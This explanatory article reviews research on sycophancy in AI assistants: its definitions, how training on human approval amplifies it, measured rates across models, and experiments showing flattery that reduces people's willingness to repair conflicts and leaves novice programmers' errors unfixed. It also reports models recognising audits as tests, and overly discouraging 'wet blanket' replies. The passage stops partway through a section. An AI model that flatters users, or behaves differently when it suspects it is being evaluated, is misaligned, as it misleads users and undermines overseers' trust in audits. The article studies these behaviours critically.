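# How harm from flattering AI assistants differs between users, and whether candour should adapt

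## What sycophancy is and what makes it costly

In research on artificial intelligence, sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, praise or validate its user beyond what the facts or its own assessment support. These assistants are chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They run on large language models, which are programs that developers train on a huge body of writing to continue text, and then train further to answer questions and hold a conversation. People ask them about software bugs, quarrels, medical symptoms and savings. A flattering answer does no harm to some of these people and serious harm to others, which raises the questions of whom sycophancy harms most and whether an assistant should be more candid with those users. Candour here means telling the user the assistant's actual assessment, including the unwelcome parts.

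Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) note in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that dictionaries tie sycophancy to insincere praise and self-interest, while most recent AI research leaves out the motive and uses the word only for a pattern in a model's output. This report follows the research usage.

### Three forms

- Sycophantic agreement is endorsing, or failing to correct, a user's mistaken belief. A user writes "I think the answer is B", and the model abandons the correct C.
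- Social sycophancy is affirming a user's actions or self-image, as distinct from factual claims. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, give the example of a user who left rubbish in a park, asks whether that was wrong, and hears that it was fine.
- Evasive sycophancy is avoiding disagreement by giving no verdict at all. A user asks whether a business plan will work, and an assistant that rates the plan as hopeless replies with a list of things to consider.

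Researchers have mostly studied sycophancy on factual matters, the only kind that can be checked against a known answer. Of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 dealt with models openly agreeing with a user's checkable error. Sixteen covered framing, hedging or omission that subtly favours the user's view, and five covered comfort that replaces criticism. These last two categories are the closest to evasion. Social sycophancy does its own harm, because people often ask an assistant for an outside opinion on a quarrel, and Cheng (2025) argues that unearned affirmation lets them act on a selective reading of events.

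Experts disagree about what counts as sycophancy. Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 of them, and 94.3% called it a significant problem in current systems. They broadly agreed that the term covers siding with a user's position and open flattery, but split over softened feedback and avoided criticism. The choice of definition can reverse a model's ranking. Gemini was the most sycophantic model in SycEval, which tests whether models give in to factual rebuttals, but the least sycophantic in ELEPHANT, which tests social sycophancy. The baseline matters too. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares a flattering assistant with a neutral one that takes no side, but the neutral assistant could itself count as evasive if it had a clear view of the matter.

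### How training produces it

Developers train assistants partly on human approval, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the gap between two scores predicts how often raters prefer one to the other. The developer then adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from the model it started as. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the known solution to this problem:

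π*(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · e^(β·r(x, y))

Here x is the prompt, y an answer, r its score, and β the strength of the training pressure. Training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its score. Suppose the starting model agrees with some false belief 20% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer one point above every correcting one. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.7, raising the rate to 40%. The same pressure raises a starting rate of 1% to less than 3%, so flattery increases most where the starting model sometimes agreed and sometimes corrected the user.

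Real reward models often have this bias. Shapira and colleagues added a user's error to questions, generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the error and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Raters can contribute to this bias without liking flattery, since some may share the user's misconception. OpenAI said that the ChatGPT update it withdrew in April 2025 had put too much weight on short-term approval, which Shapira and colleagues describe as consistent with their account.

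Training on human approval is probably not the only source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from successive stages of training. Even the base models, which had not been trained on approval, favoured a claim made in the prompt, and favoured it more when it came from a professor than from an unreliable source. They rarely dropped a correct answer when challenged only with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", but this habit appeared at every later stage. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) followed 741 snapshots of 30 models in training and found both habits in most of the models before the final stages, which then increased or reduced them.

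The two studies conflict on when models learn to back down, which may be partly because their tests differ. Yao and colleagues challenged the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions. Huang and Cai wrote verdicts on moral stories into the conversation as if the model had given them, then challenged those verdicts. Some base models are also trained on instruction-style data before any training on approval. In one of them, OLMo-3 7B, the extra chance of giving way to an opposing opinion rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps of such data being added. Huang and Cai also found that models with the same base but different later training give way on different questions, so two assistants with the same average score may fail different users.

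### How sycophantic current models are

No single figure covers the models of late 2026, and the evidence is mixed. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the report published with the model, described sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. It also recorded a slight rise in "wet blanket" responses, which discourage, dismiss or moralise too much. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports child-safety and mental-health results comparable to those of the previous model.

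A developer's own scores are open to doubt because models increasingly detect that they are being tested, and a model might flatter less in an audit than in ordinary use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or even the direction of the effect on the model's behaviour.

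Outside tests are less encouraging. Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more"), a Russian news report of November 2026, describes a study in which Stanford researchers tested twenty language models released between mid-2024 and late 2026 for 50 widely cited quirks. Nearly half of the quirks had almost disappeared from the newer models, but three, including sycophancy, had grown stronger. The same month, BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) reported a study by UNESCO and University College London in which users could quickly get popular models to abandon established climate facts. These findings don't contradict Anthropic's claim, which compares one model with one predecessor, but they count against the idea that sycophancy is fading across the industry.

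Google's models showed a similar lack of progress a year ago. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) scored 8,830 answers from eight Gemini models, collected between October 2025 and January 2026, on a scale from 1 (neutral) to 5 (enthusiastic validation). The best Gemini 3.0 model averaged 1.42, and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 1.43. Demands for praise drew far more flattery (3.27) than requests for help with something unethical (1.72), but a single instruction to put truth above agreement cut the score for demands for praise to 1.28. The near-tie between generations is somewhat uncertain because the best Gemini 3.0 model was also the main judge.

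How much a model flatters people also depends on how they reach it. Klem and Peters cite a review in which 96% of 113 studies had tested models mainly through the API, the programming interface for developers, while the public mostly uses apps and websites. They gave the same posts about personal conflicts to the API and consumer versions of ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, all since superseded. The consumer versions were generally more sycophantic, with odds up to 7.56 times as high. DeepSeek reversed the pattern on one measure, clearing both sides of the same quarrel of blame in 82.3% of cases through the API and 43% on its consumer site. So a programmer using the API may often get less flattery than a lay user who asks the same thing, even before considering any difference in how the two react to it.

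### Vulnerability and stakes

Vulnerability is a condition that makes a user easier to mislead or less able to cope with the consequences. It can be lasting, as with youth, chronic illness or low skill in the subject at hand, or temporary, as with grief, panic or a debt due in a few days. Skill varies by subject, so a surgeon may be a novice about pensions. Lists of protected groups tend to cover the lasting kind of vulnerability. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy*, a set of questions for companies to answer, covers children, teenagers and "other vulnerable groups" separately from the general population, even though the general population includes people who will be bereaved next month.

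A user's passing emotional state can also change what the assistant says. Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, described the same situations to nine older open-weight models in different emotional terms. Signs of distress and requests for reassurance often made the models more affirming.

Stakes depend on the decision rather than the person, and are measured by how large and how reversible the consequences would be if the user acted on the answer. A twelve-year-old who wants praise for a hamster's name is vulnerable but has almost nothing at stake. A calm, competent adult about to sign away a house has a great deal at stake without being vulnerable.

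### A formula for expected harm

A simple product keeps these elements apart. It is this reference's own device and no study has estimated it as a whole:

H = f × a × m × L × (1 − r)

H is the expected harm from one request for advice, and f is the chance that the user's plan is flawed. a is the chance that the model endorses a flawed plan, and m is the chance that this endorsement leads the user to do something that a candid answer would have prevented. L is the resulting loss, and r is the share of it that later correction recovers. The two cases below are invented.

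| | Programmer with a bug | Saver moving a pension |
|---|---|---|
| f, plan is flawed | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| a, model endorses it | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| m, endorsement tips the decision | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| L, loss | $100 | $50,000 |
| r, share recovered | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| H, expected harm | $1 | $810 |

Flattery leads the programmer to accept a bad fix in 10% of cases (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4), and each one costs $10 once testing has caught most of the damage. It leads the saver to make a bad transfer in only 1.8% of cases, but each of those leaves a loss of $45,000. The saver therefore loses $810 on average, compared with $1 for the programmer, even though the model flatters the saver less often and the saver is harder to mislead. The difference comes entirely from the size of the loss and the difficulty of undoing it.

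Low skill probably raises f and m and lowers r, because a novice is slower to notice that something has gone wrong. Panic may raise m, and the experiment by Huang, Fu and Ren suggests it can raise a too. Frequency also matters, since a programmer who asks twenty such questions a day reaches the saver's $810 in about 40 working days.

The formula leaves out the harm an overly discouraging assistant does when it talks someone out of a sound plan. Anyone arguing for more candour has to weigh that harm against the harm candour prevents. The formula also fits badly when the damage doesn't come from a single decision, as when a false belief grows over weeks of conversation.

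### Moderation: comparing groups

Moderation means that the size of an effect differs between groups. Suppose researchers give novices either a candid or a flattering assistant, and the novices get 20% of decisions wrong with the candid one and 35% wrong with the flattering one. Flattery has harmed these novices, but the researchers can't tell whether it harms novices more than experts, because no experts took part.

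To find out whether flattery harms one group more than the other, researchers need to randomly assign the members of each group to one of the two assistants. Suppose flattery raises the experts' error rate from 5% to 20%. The novices make more errors with either assistant, but flattery also raises their error rate by 15 percentage points. Measured in percentage points, the effect is the same in both groups, so there is no moderation. Measured as a ratio, the effect is larger for the experts, whose errors quadruple while the novices' errors less than double. A study therefore has to choose its scale in advance. Percentage points are the relevant scale for expected harm, which is the probability of an error multiplied by the loss it causes.

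It is a common mistake to conclude that two groups differ because an effect is statistically significant in only one of them. If flattery adds 15 points among novices and 8 among experts, each with a standard error of 6, only the first result is significant. But the 7-point difference between them has a standard error of about 8.5, so it could easily be due to chance. Detecting a difference between two halves of a sample as reliably as an overall effect of the same size takes about four times as many people. Klem and Peters ran the right kind of test, though on models rather than users, when they checked whether the gap between app and API varied across the four systems.

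Researchers cannot assign youth or grief at random, so even a proper comparison leaves the cause open. A larger effect among teenagers might come from their age or from something that goes with it, such as the hours they spend with a chatbot. Studies also differ in which factor they measure. Experiments that show everyone the same flattering answers isolate m, while tests of the models measure a. Incident reports show how large L can be, but they do not count the similar users who heard the same flattery and came to no harm.

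## Adults asking about a personal conflict

Most adults who ask an assistant about a quarrel are not in crisis, and the effect of flattery on them is the baseline for judging whether another group fares worse. The main evidence is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. They first measured how often 11 models took the user's side, then ran three experiments on 2,405 US adults. All three were preregistered, meaning the researchers filed their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance.

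### How often models take the user's side

Between March and August 2025, the researchers tested models including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Newer models have since replaced these four. Each model answered 3,027 requests for personal advice that already had a human answer, usually the top-voted reply on Reddit and sometimes a newspaper columnist's. GPT-4o then labelled every answer as endorsing what the user had done or planned, rejecting it, or doing neither clearly. The endorsement rate is endorsements divided by endorsements plus rejections.

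Human advisers endorsed the user in 39% of their clear verdicts. The models averaged 87%, ranging from 77% (Mistral-7B) to 94% (DeepSeek-V3), calculated from the counts in a preprint under the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025). The difference is 48 percentage points, so the paper's headline figure, that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans", is also in percentage points, although it reads like a ratio. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* repeated it as "49 percent more likely than a human". The models endorsed users more than twice as often as the human advisers did.

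The researchers excluded neutral replies and implicit endorsements from this calculation because human checkers could not reliably tell them apart. This removed 57–86% of each model's replies and over two-thirds of the human ones. When every reply is counted, the models explicitly endorsed the user about 25% of the time and people about 12%. The ratio is still two to one, but the gap is only 13 points, and Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B were no more affirming than the people.

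The researchers also had the models judge 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers decide who was at fault. They chose only posts where readers had blamed the poster. In one, a new mother complained that a food courier had left her meal without knocking, even though she had put up a "do not knock" sign. GPT-4o judged that she was not at fault. On average, the models cleared the poster in 51% of these posts.

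The 0% reflects how the researchers picked the posts, so any disagreement with Reddit counts as siding with the user. The models had to choose between two labels, and choosing at random would have scored 50%. The 51% alone therefore doesn't show whether the models were flattering users or judging poorly. Klem and Peters tested this better by giving models both sides of the same quarrel, since a model that clears both cannot be judging either on its merits. Free-form answers to the Reddit posts scored somewhat higher, at 56%.

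The last set contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The models endorsed 47% of these on average, again counting only clear verdicts, with rates ranging from 22% for Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek. This set had no human comparison.

More recent figures from real use are lower, though they measure something different. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of them, and in 25% of those about relationships. Users argued back more often in relationship chats (21%, against 15% elsewhere), and Claude was twice as likely to flatter them when they did. Anthropic then trained Claude on invented relationship cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 showed half the relationship sycophancy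 of Opus 4.6 in a stress test. Many other things changed between the two models, so Anthropic does not attribute the drop to the new data alone.

### The three experiments

In the first experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels taken from Reddit. In one, a man told relatives at Christmas that his wife was pregnant, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Reddit readers had judged each poster to be in the wrong, though the participants did not know this. Half the participants read an AI reply that cleared them and half read one that blamed them. The researchers also varied the tone, from machine-like to warm and chatty. In the second experiment, 801 people read the same machine-like replies, and the researchers told half of them a person had written the reply.

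The third experiment is closest to ordinary use. Its 800 participants each recalled a real conflict similar to one of four examples, such as leaving a sibling out of a party, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers gave the chatbot, GPT-4o, a hidden instruction to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. They told both versions to stay polite and empathetic. When they fed the same conversations to the standard GPT-4o and GPT-5, both models endorsed users about as often as the flattering version did.

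Participants then rated how right they had been, how willing they were to repair the relationship (by apologising, doing something to make it better, or changing something about themselves), and what they thought of the adviser. The table shows the effect of the flattering reply compared with the disapproving one, in points on 7-point scales (0 to 7 for trust). The first column is for replies in the machine-like tone.

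| | Imagined quarrel, tone varied | Imagined quarrel, stated source varied | Real quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Wish to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Rated quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |

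In the live chat, people rated their feeling of being in the right at about 5.1 after talking to the flattering version and about 4.1, near the middle of the scale, after the disapproving one. Their willingness to repair the relationship was about 4.2 with the flattering version and about 4.7 with the disapproving one. Both effects were much smaller than for the imagined quarrels, probably because people already have a view of their own conflicts. If so, imagined cases exaggerate the effect of flattery in practice.

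A warm tone made no significant difference to either outcome. Whether people thought the reply came from a person or an AI also made no significant difference, although they trusted the supposed person more. The flattering chatbot asked users to consider the other person's side in fewer than 10% of its replies, and Cheng and colleagues suggest this narrowing of attention as one possible cause.

### Why flattery persists

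People preferred the flattering adviser even though it was worse for their judgement. Cheng and colleagues argue that training on approval encourages flattery, and that companies gain little by resisting it because agreeable models attract use. They doubt that the market will correct this and suggest that regulators require audits of sycophancy before a model's release.

People's preference for flattering assistants is real but fairly modest. In the live chat, they rated the replies of an assistant that called their behaviour unjustified for eight turns only about half a point lower than those of the flattering one. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a fairer comparison, in which 500 people briefly tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant without labels. The flattering one received 54.6% of the votes, well above the one-third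 expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Anthropic's work on relationship advice suggests that a developer will sometimes train against the preference without a regulator's order.

Users may not notice the flattery because it often sounds like analysis. Stanford University (2026) gives the example of a user who had pretended to be unemployed to a girlfriend for two years. In the model's reply, the user's actions "seem to stem from a genuine desire to understand" the relationship. In the live experiment, 7% of people who had talked to the flattering version described it as objective or unbiased without being prompted, about the same as for the disapproving version (8%).

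Warning people about flattery does little to protect them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with the same flattering GPT-4o. Some saw a banner warning that it might validate them even when they were wrong. The warning slightly lowered their trust in the assistant and their wish to use it again. It did not significantly change how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends, though the results don't rule out a small benefit. Labels might therefore make flattery less commercially rewarding while leaving its effect on users mostly intact.

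### Objections to the experiments

The main weakness is the comparison group. None of the three experiments included people who got no advice or a neutral answer, so the one-point gap in the live chat could come from flattery raising people's confidence, disapproval lowering it, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that readers often took replies meant to be neutral as approval.

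Later work suggests that disapproval may account for part of the gap. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* includes a test on 1,099 people that compared a flattering assistant with a neutral one after one conversation about a conflict. The flattering assistant did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. These outcomes differ from feeling in the right, so this result can be consistent with the earlier one.

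It is also unclear whether the disapproving chatbot was the candid one. For the imagined quarrels, it agreed with the human verdict, so the flattering reply was plausibly wrong. For the real quarrels, the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous situations, in which reasonable people could side with either party, and the disapproving chatbot blamed every participant it talked to. Some of them were probably in the right. The live chat shows that an assistant's stance can change how people see their own conflicts, but not how often it moved them away from the truth.

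Another objection is that each participant had only one conversation. Dana Calacci, who studies the social impact of AI at Pennsylvania State University, told Scientific American that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer someone uses a model, and expects the effects to compound. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* partly tests this with a three-week study that assigned 1,364 adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations each.

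By the end, the flattered group was slightly less satisfied with its real-world social life than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), but spent no less time with other people. Its members were also nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the AI as to friends and family. Their certainty in their own views did not build up over the sessions, and their intellectual humility did not fall relative to the neutral group. So some effects last beyond one chat, but there is no sign yet that people grow steadily more self-righteous. The assistants kept no memory between sessions, which might have limited any build-up.

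Willingness to apologise is also only a stated intention. Cheng and colleagues came closer to measuring behaviour by having people in the imagined quarrels write a message to the other person. Among those who had read the disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the flattering one. But the recipients were fictional, so apologising had no real consequences.

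In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how much of a real £97 lottery prize to give to charity after talking to GPT-5.5, to another participant, or to nobody. GPT-5.5 affirmed what the person wanted to do in 87% of conversations, while human advisers did so in 47%. But average donations did not differ significantly (£25.80 with the AI, £28.30 with a person and £30.40 with no advice).

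This result should slightly lower confidence that flattery changes what people do. When the advisers named a sum, GPT-5.5 and the humans suggested nearly the same amount, about £36, so the two kinds of advice differed less than the affirmation rates imply. Each group had about 150 people, and there was only weak evidence that the AI group did not differ from the group without advice. Giving to charity, unlike apologising, also involves no injured party and no admission of fault. Studies of other choices have also used a no-chat control, including an experiment that covered 30 decisions and is relevant to choices about money, but no comparable study has followed people to see whether they apologised.

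In a letter published in *Science* in July 2026, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questions the human side of the comparison. Meng argues, as quoted in Simanaitis (2026), *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, that top-rated online comments may not reflect how people talk in real life, where they flatter too. Meng also warns that reducing sycophancy could make assistants seem less empathetic and so less useful, and calls the balance between support and disagreement an open problem, particularly for vulnerable people.

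In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues agree that no single human baseline is right, because people use the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They defend strangers as a fair standard for the neutral outsider role and report that the result also held when they used paid online raters as the baseline. They leave open whether friends would flatter less or more than strangers.

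The donation experiment supports their claim about strangers. Maier and colleagues share Meng's doubt about Reddit, where they say people tend to be argumentative, so they recruited advisers from the same pool as the people asking. The AI still affirmed askers more often than the human advisers did, by 40 points. Most of that gap came from advisers staying noncommittal, since they rarely challenged the asker outright (3%, against 0% for the AI). These paid strangers may also be blunter than a friend who has to keep the friendship.

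### Whether some adults were more affected

Cheng and colleagues report that the effects held when they controlled for demographics, personality, attitudes to AI and familiarity with it. It is tempting to conclude that flattery affects all these people equally, but controlling for a trait does not test that. Let F be 1 for the flattering reply and 0 for the other, and let T be a trait such as age. A control and a test of moderation are different equations:

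Control: outcome = a + b·F + c·T

Moderation: outcome = a + b·F + c·T + d·(F × T)

In the first equation, b is the average effect of flattery, and c accounts for older people being more or less willing to apologise regardless of what they read. Only d, in the second equation, measures whether flattery affects older people differently. Suppose flattery raised the sense of being right by two points among people under 35 and had no effect on the rest, with equal numbers in each group. The average effect would be one point, and controlling for age would not change it, because random assignment gives both versions of the chatbot a similar mix of ages. An average effect can therefore remain after every control is added, even if the effect differs greatly between groups.

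The researchers also tested whether users' traits changed the effects of flattery. Across the first experiment and the live chat, only attitudes to AI made a significant difference after correction for multiple tests, and only in the first experiment. There, people with more positive attitudes gained more certainty from flattery, by 0.31 points for each point on the attitude scale. In the live chat, the corrected result was far from significant. No trait changed the effect on trust or on the wish to return.

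Attitudes to AI may still matter more than this suggests. For each additional point of enthusiasm for AI, flattery reduced willingness to repair by an extra 0.21 points in one experiment and 0.20 in the other. Neither estimate remained significant after the correction, but two similar estimates from separate samples are a better hint of a real effect than either alone.

In the second experiment, flattery also had more effect on people who rated the adviser as objective. This is weaker evidence about who is susceptible, because they gave the rating after reading the reply. If the reply convinced them, they might well have rated the adviser as objective for that reason.

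The tests could also have missed sizeable differences. Judging by the published margin of error, if flattery had reduced willingness to repair three times as much in one half of the live-chat sample as in the other, the study would more likely than not have missed it. The later paper *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* also found no moderation, as the effects were not concentrated among people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more prior trust in AI. Of the traits examined in either set of tests, weak social ties come closest to a vulnerability. Neither set compared people in a mental health crisis with others, and both studied adults. The researchers also fixed the chatbot's stance by instruction, so the user's mood could not influence how much it flattered.

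The results still show that flattery affects more than a small, susceptible minority. On a scale from 1 to 7, nobody's answer can rise by more than six points, so an average rise of 1.03 means that at least one in six participants felt more in the right than they would have with the disapproving version. If those people started near the average of 4.1, the share is at least a third.

Cheng and colleagues go further and suggest that "almost anyone can be susceptible". An average effect cannot establish that, because most participants may have been unaffected. The experiments also can't show whether a person in crisis would be hurt more, because the researchers kept to fairly low-stakes quarrels to avoid distressing anyone. For ordinary adults, the likely harm from one flattering answer is that an apology comes late or never. But such answers are fairly common. By Anthropic's figures, about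 one in 550 Claude conversations in spring 2026 was a request for relationship advice that got a sycophantic reply.

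## Novices solving a technical problem

Few quarrels have an answer that everyone accepts, so it is hard to show in experiments on quarrels whether flattery leads people away from the truth. Technical problems are easier to score because a repair either works or doesn't. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) used such problems in *Invisible Saboteurs* to measure how a validating chatbot harms novices.

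### The debugging experiment

The 24 participants were undergraduates aged 20 to 23 who knew the basics of machine learning, mostly from an introductory course. Each had to fix four conceptual errors that the researchers had planted in each of two short programs. One program trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict who earns a high income. The other trained a logistic regression, which gives each input a weight, to predict which wines are good. Every student used a validating chatbot for one program and a corrective chatbot for the other, spending 10 to 15 minutes on each. The researchers varied the order and which chatbot went with which program.

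Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1, which newer models have since replaced, and both worked in two stages. The first model compared the student's message with a list of the planted errors and common misconceptions about the task, then noted what the student seemed to believe and misunderstand, which is a simple form of user modelling. The second model used these notes, the code and the conversation to write the reply.

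The two versions differed only in the second model's instructions. The validating version had to affirm the student's beliefs "even if they are flawed", offer solutions that fitted them, and never hint at a better answer. The corrective version had no instructions about agreement, because GPT-4.1 corrected misconceptions without being told to once it had an explicit list of them. On 80 questions that contained a mistake, a judge model found the validating version more validating in 90% of comparisons and the corrective version more accurate in 68%. On open questions without a mistake, the two did not differ significantly.

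### One error, two chatbots

One planted error in the income program caused overfitting, which means that a model memorises its training examples and then does badly on new ones. The code set no limit on the depth of the trees, so they could keep splitting the data until they fitted chance patterns in the sample. A printout in the paper, apparently from this program, shows an F1 score for high earners of 0.78 on the training data and only 0.13 on the test data. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of high earners the model finds with the share of its picks that are right. The remedy is to limit the trees' depth.

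Suppose a student decides that overfitting is unlikely because the dataset has only six input columns. The paper prints the first model's notes on this belief, which include the student's reasoning and the correction that deep trees can overfit even with few columns and many examples. The corrective chatbot can use the notes to explain the mistake and suggest a depth limit. The validating chatbot has to agree that overfitting is unlikely, avoid mentioning depth, and help with whatever the student wants to try instead, such as rescaling the inputs, which makes no difference to a random forest.

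Correction does not always work. The corrective chatbot directly told one student who held this belief that the belief was wrong, but the student ignored the advice and later rated the chatbot as unreliable for insisting on overfitting. Another student brought a mistaken idea about the wine program to the validating chatbot, received irrelevant code, and spent several turns trying to make it run. "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," the student said afterwards.

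### Performance and beliefs

Bo and colleagues scored each student's program by how much of the gap it closed between the broken version and a fully repaired one:

relative improvement = (F1_student − F1_broken) / (F1_repaired − F1_broken)

If the broken program scored 0.10 and the fully repaired one 0.50, a student who reached 0.30 would have achieved 50% of the possible improvement. A student who made the program worse would get a negative percentage.

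| | Corrective chatbot | Validating chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Average relative improvement | 49.3% | 4.8% |
| Share of the session spent over-relying | 3% | 47.4% |
| Change in confidence-weighted beliefs | Improved (p = .001) | No significant change (p = .51) |

The difference in improvement is statistically significant (p = .003), but its size is uncertain. The published test result implies a 95% interval of roughly 17 to 72 percentage points. Students who used the validating chatbot had an average improvement indistinguishable from zero. No student worked without a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether validation was worse than no help at all.

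Before and after each session, students rated 12 statements, such as "The model does not suffer from overfitting", from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). The researchers reversed the sign for false statements, so that a positive score always meant a correct belief, and averaged the results. The corrective chatbot raised this average, but the number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly between the two chatbots. The corrective chatbot therefore mainly affected how confident students were in the correct answers.

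In Bo and colleagues' study, students' mistaken beliefs moved towards the truth with the corrective chatbot (p = .028) and did not change significantly in either direction with the validating one (p = .77). Bo and colleagues conclude that sycophancy can reinforce misconceptions, but these results better support the weaker claim that it mostly leaves students with misconceptions that a corrective chatbot would have reduced.

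Over-reliance here means changing the code wrongly after following the chatbot's advice. Students asked both chatbots similar proportions of mistaken questions and followed their advice about equally often, so the validating chatbot gave worse advice but did not make students more likely to follow it. The gap in over-reliance between 47.4% and 3% is therefore partly a result of the study's design, since a chatbot that corrects mistakes gives little bad advice to follow.

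In interviews, 17 of the 24 students (71%) described no difference related to sycophancy. Twelve noticed no difference, and five mentioned only differences such as tone, formatting or depth of explanation. Some blamed themselves, including one who attributed a worse session with the validating chatbot to asking uninformed questions. Ratings of helpfulness and reliability did not differ significantly, although students said the corrective chatbot offered more alternative ideas.

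Users don't always take candour so well. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), which covers everyday tasks, participants rated an objective assistant 3.66 for respect on average, and the most sycophantic version 4.47. Tone might explain the difference between the studies, because Bo and colleagues' corrective chatbot kept GPT-4.1's friendly tone.

### Prior use of AI

The researchers also tested whether frequent users of AI were less affected. Let S be 1 for the validating chatbot and 0 for the corrective one. Let U be 1 for heavy AI users and 0 for light ones, as the paper's interpretation implies. The relevant part of the regression for confidence-weighted beliefs is:

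final score = … − 21.58·S + 17.15·(S × U)

Compared with the corrective chatbot, the validating one lowered the final score by about 22 points for light users but only about 4 points for heavy users (−21.58 + 17.15). Bo and colleagues take this as a sign that experience with AI protects people.

The evidence for that is weak. The interaction is only about twice its standard error, which normally gives a p-value of about .04, but the paper reports p < .02. The regression also has no term for U alone, so it cannot record a general advantage for heavy users. If heavy users finished 10 points higher with either chatbot, and validation hurt both groups equally, the regression would still show an interaction of about 10 points. Adjusting for students' earlier beliefs, as the researchers did, might remove only part of this problem.

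Heavy users were not significantly more likely to notice flattery, and the interaction did not appear in the number of correct beliefs. Both results also count against the idea that heavy users had learned to see through flattery. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), the 30-decision experiment discussed under choices about money, also compares frequent and infrequent users.

### Limits of the experiment

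The experiment had no expert group, so it shows harm to novices but not that novices suffer more than experts. The students' scores on a five-question machine learning quiz ranged from one to five, and could have hinted at whether knowledge reduces the harm. But the regression only controlled for the scores and did not test whether validation did less harm to students who knew more. Heavy AI use does not measure that knowledge, since a person can use chatbots daily and know little about random forests.

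The sample was also small and came from one university. The effect was probably larger than in ordinary use, because the researchers instructed one chatbot to agree with everything and gave the other notes based on an answer key. They urged students to begin with their own theories. In pilot sessions, both chatbots had given similar answers to open requests such as "tell me what's wrong with the code". A novice may therefore get less flattery by asking an open question.

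### Why lack of knowledge could matter

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested a chatbot that had not been instructed to flatter. They asked 557 adults to work out a hidden rule about sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants gave their best guess and their confidence in it, and GPT-5.1 supplied another example between rounds.

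Of those who used the default chatbot, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random sequences of even numbers. Confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100 with the default chatbot and fell by 56.8 with the random sequences. More people dropped out of the random group, so the exact gap is uncertain. Among those whose chatbot was told to praise them, 11.8% found the rule, which is no worse than the default, so the choice of examples probably mattered more than compliments.

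The mechanism does not require the user to be vain or careless. A rational person revises a belief h after seeing an example d by Bayes' rule:

p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) · p(h)

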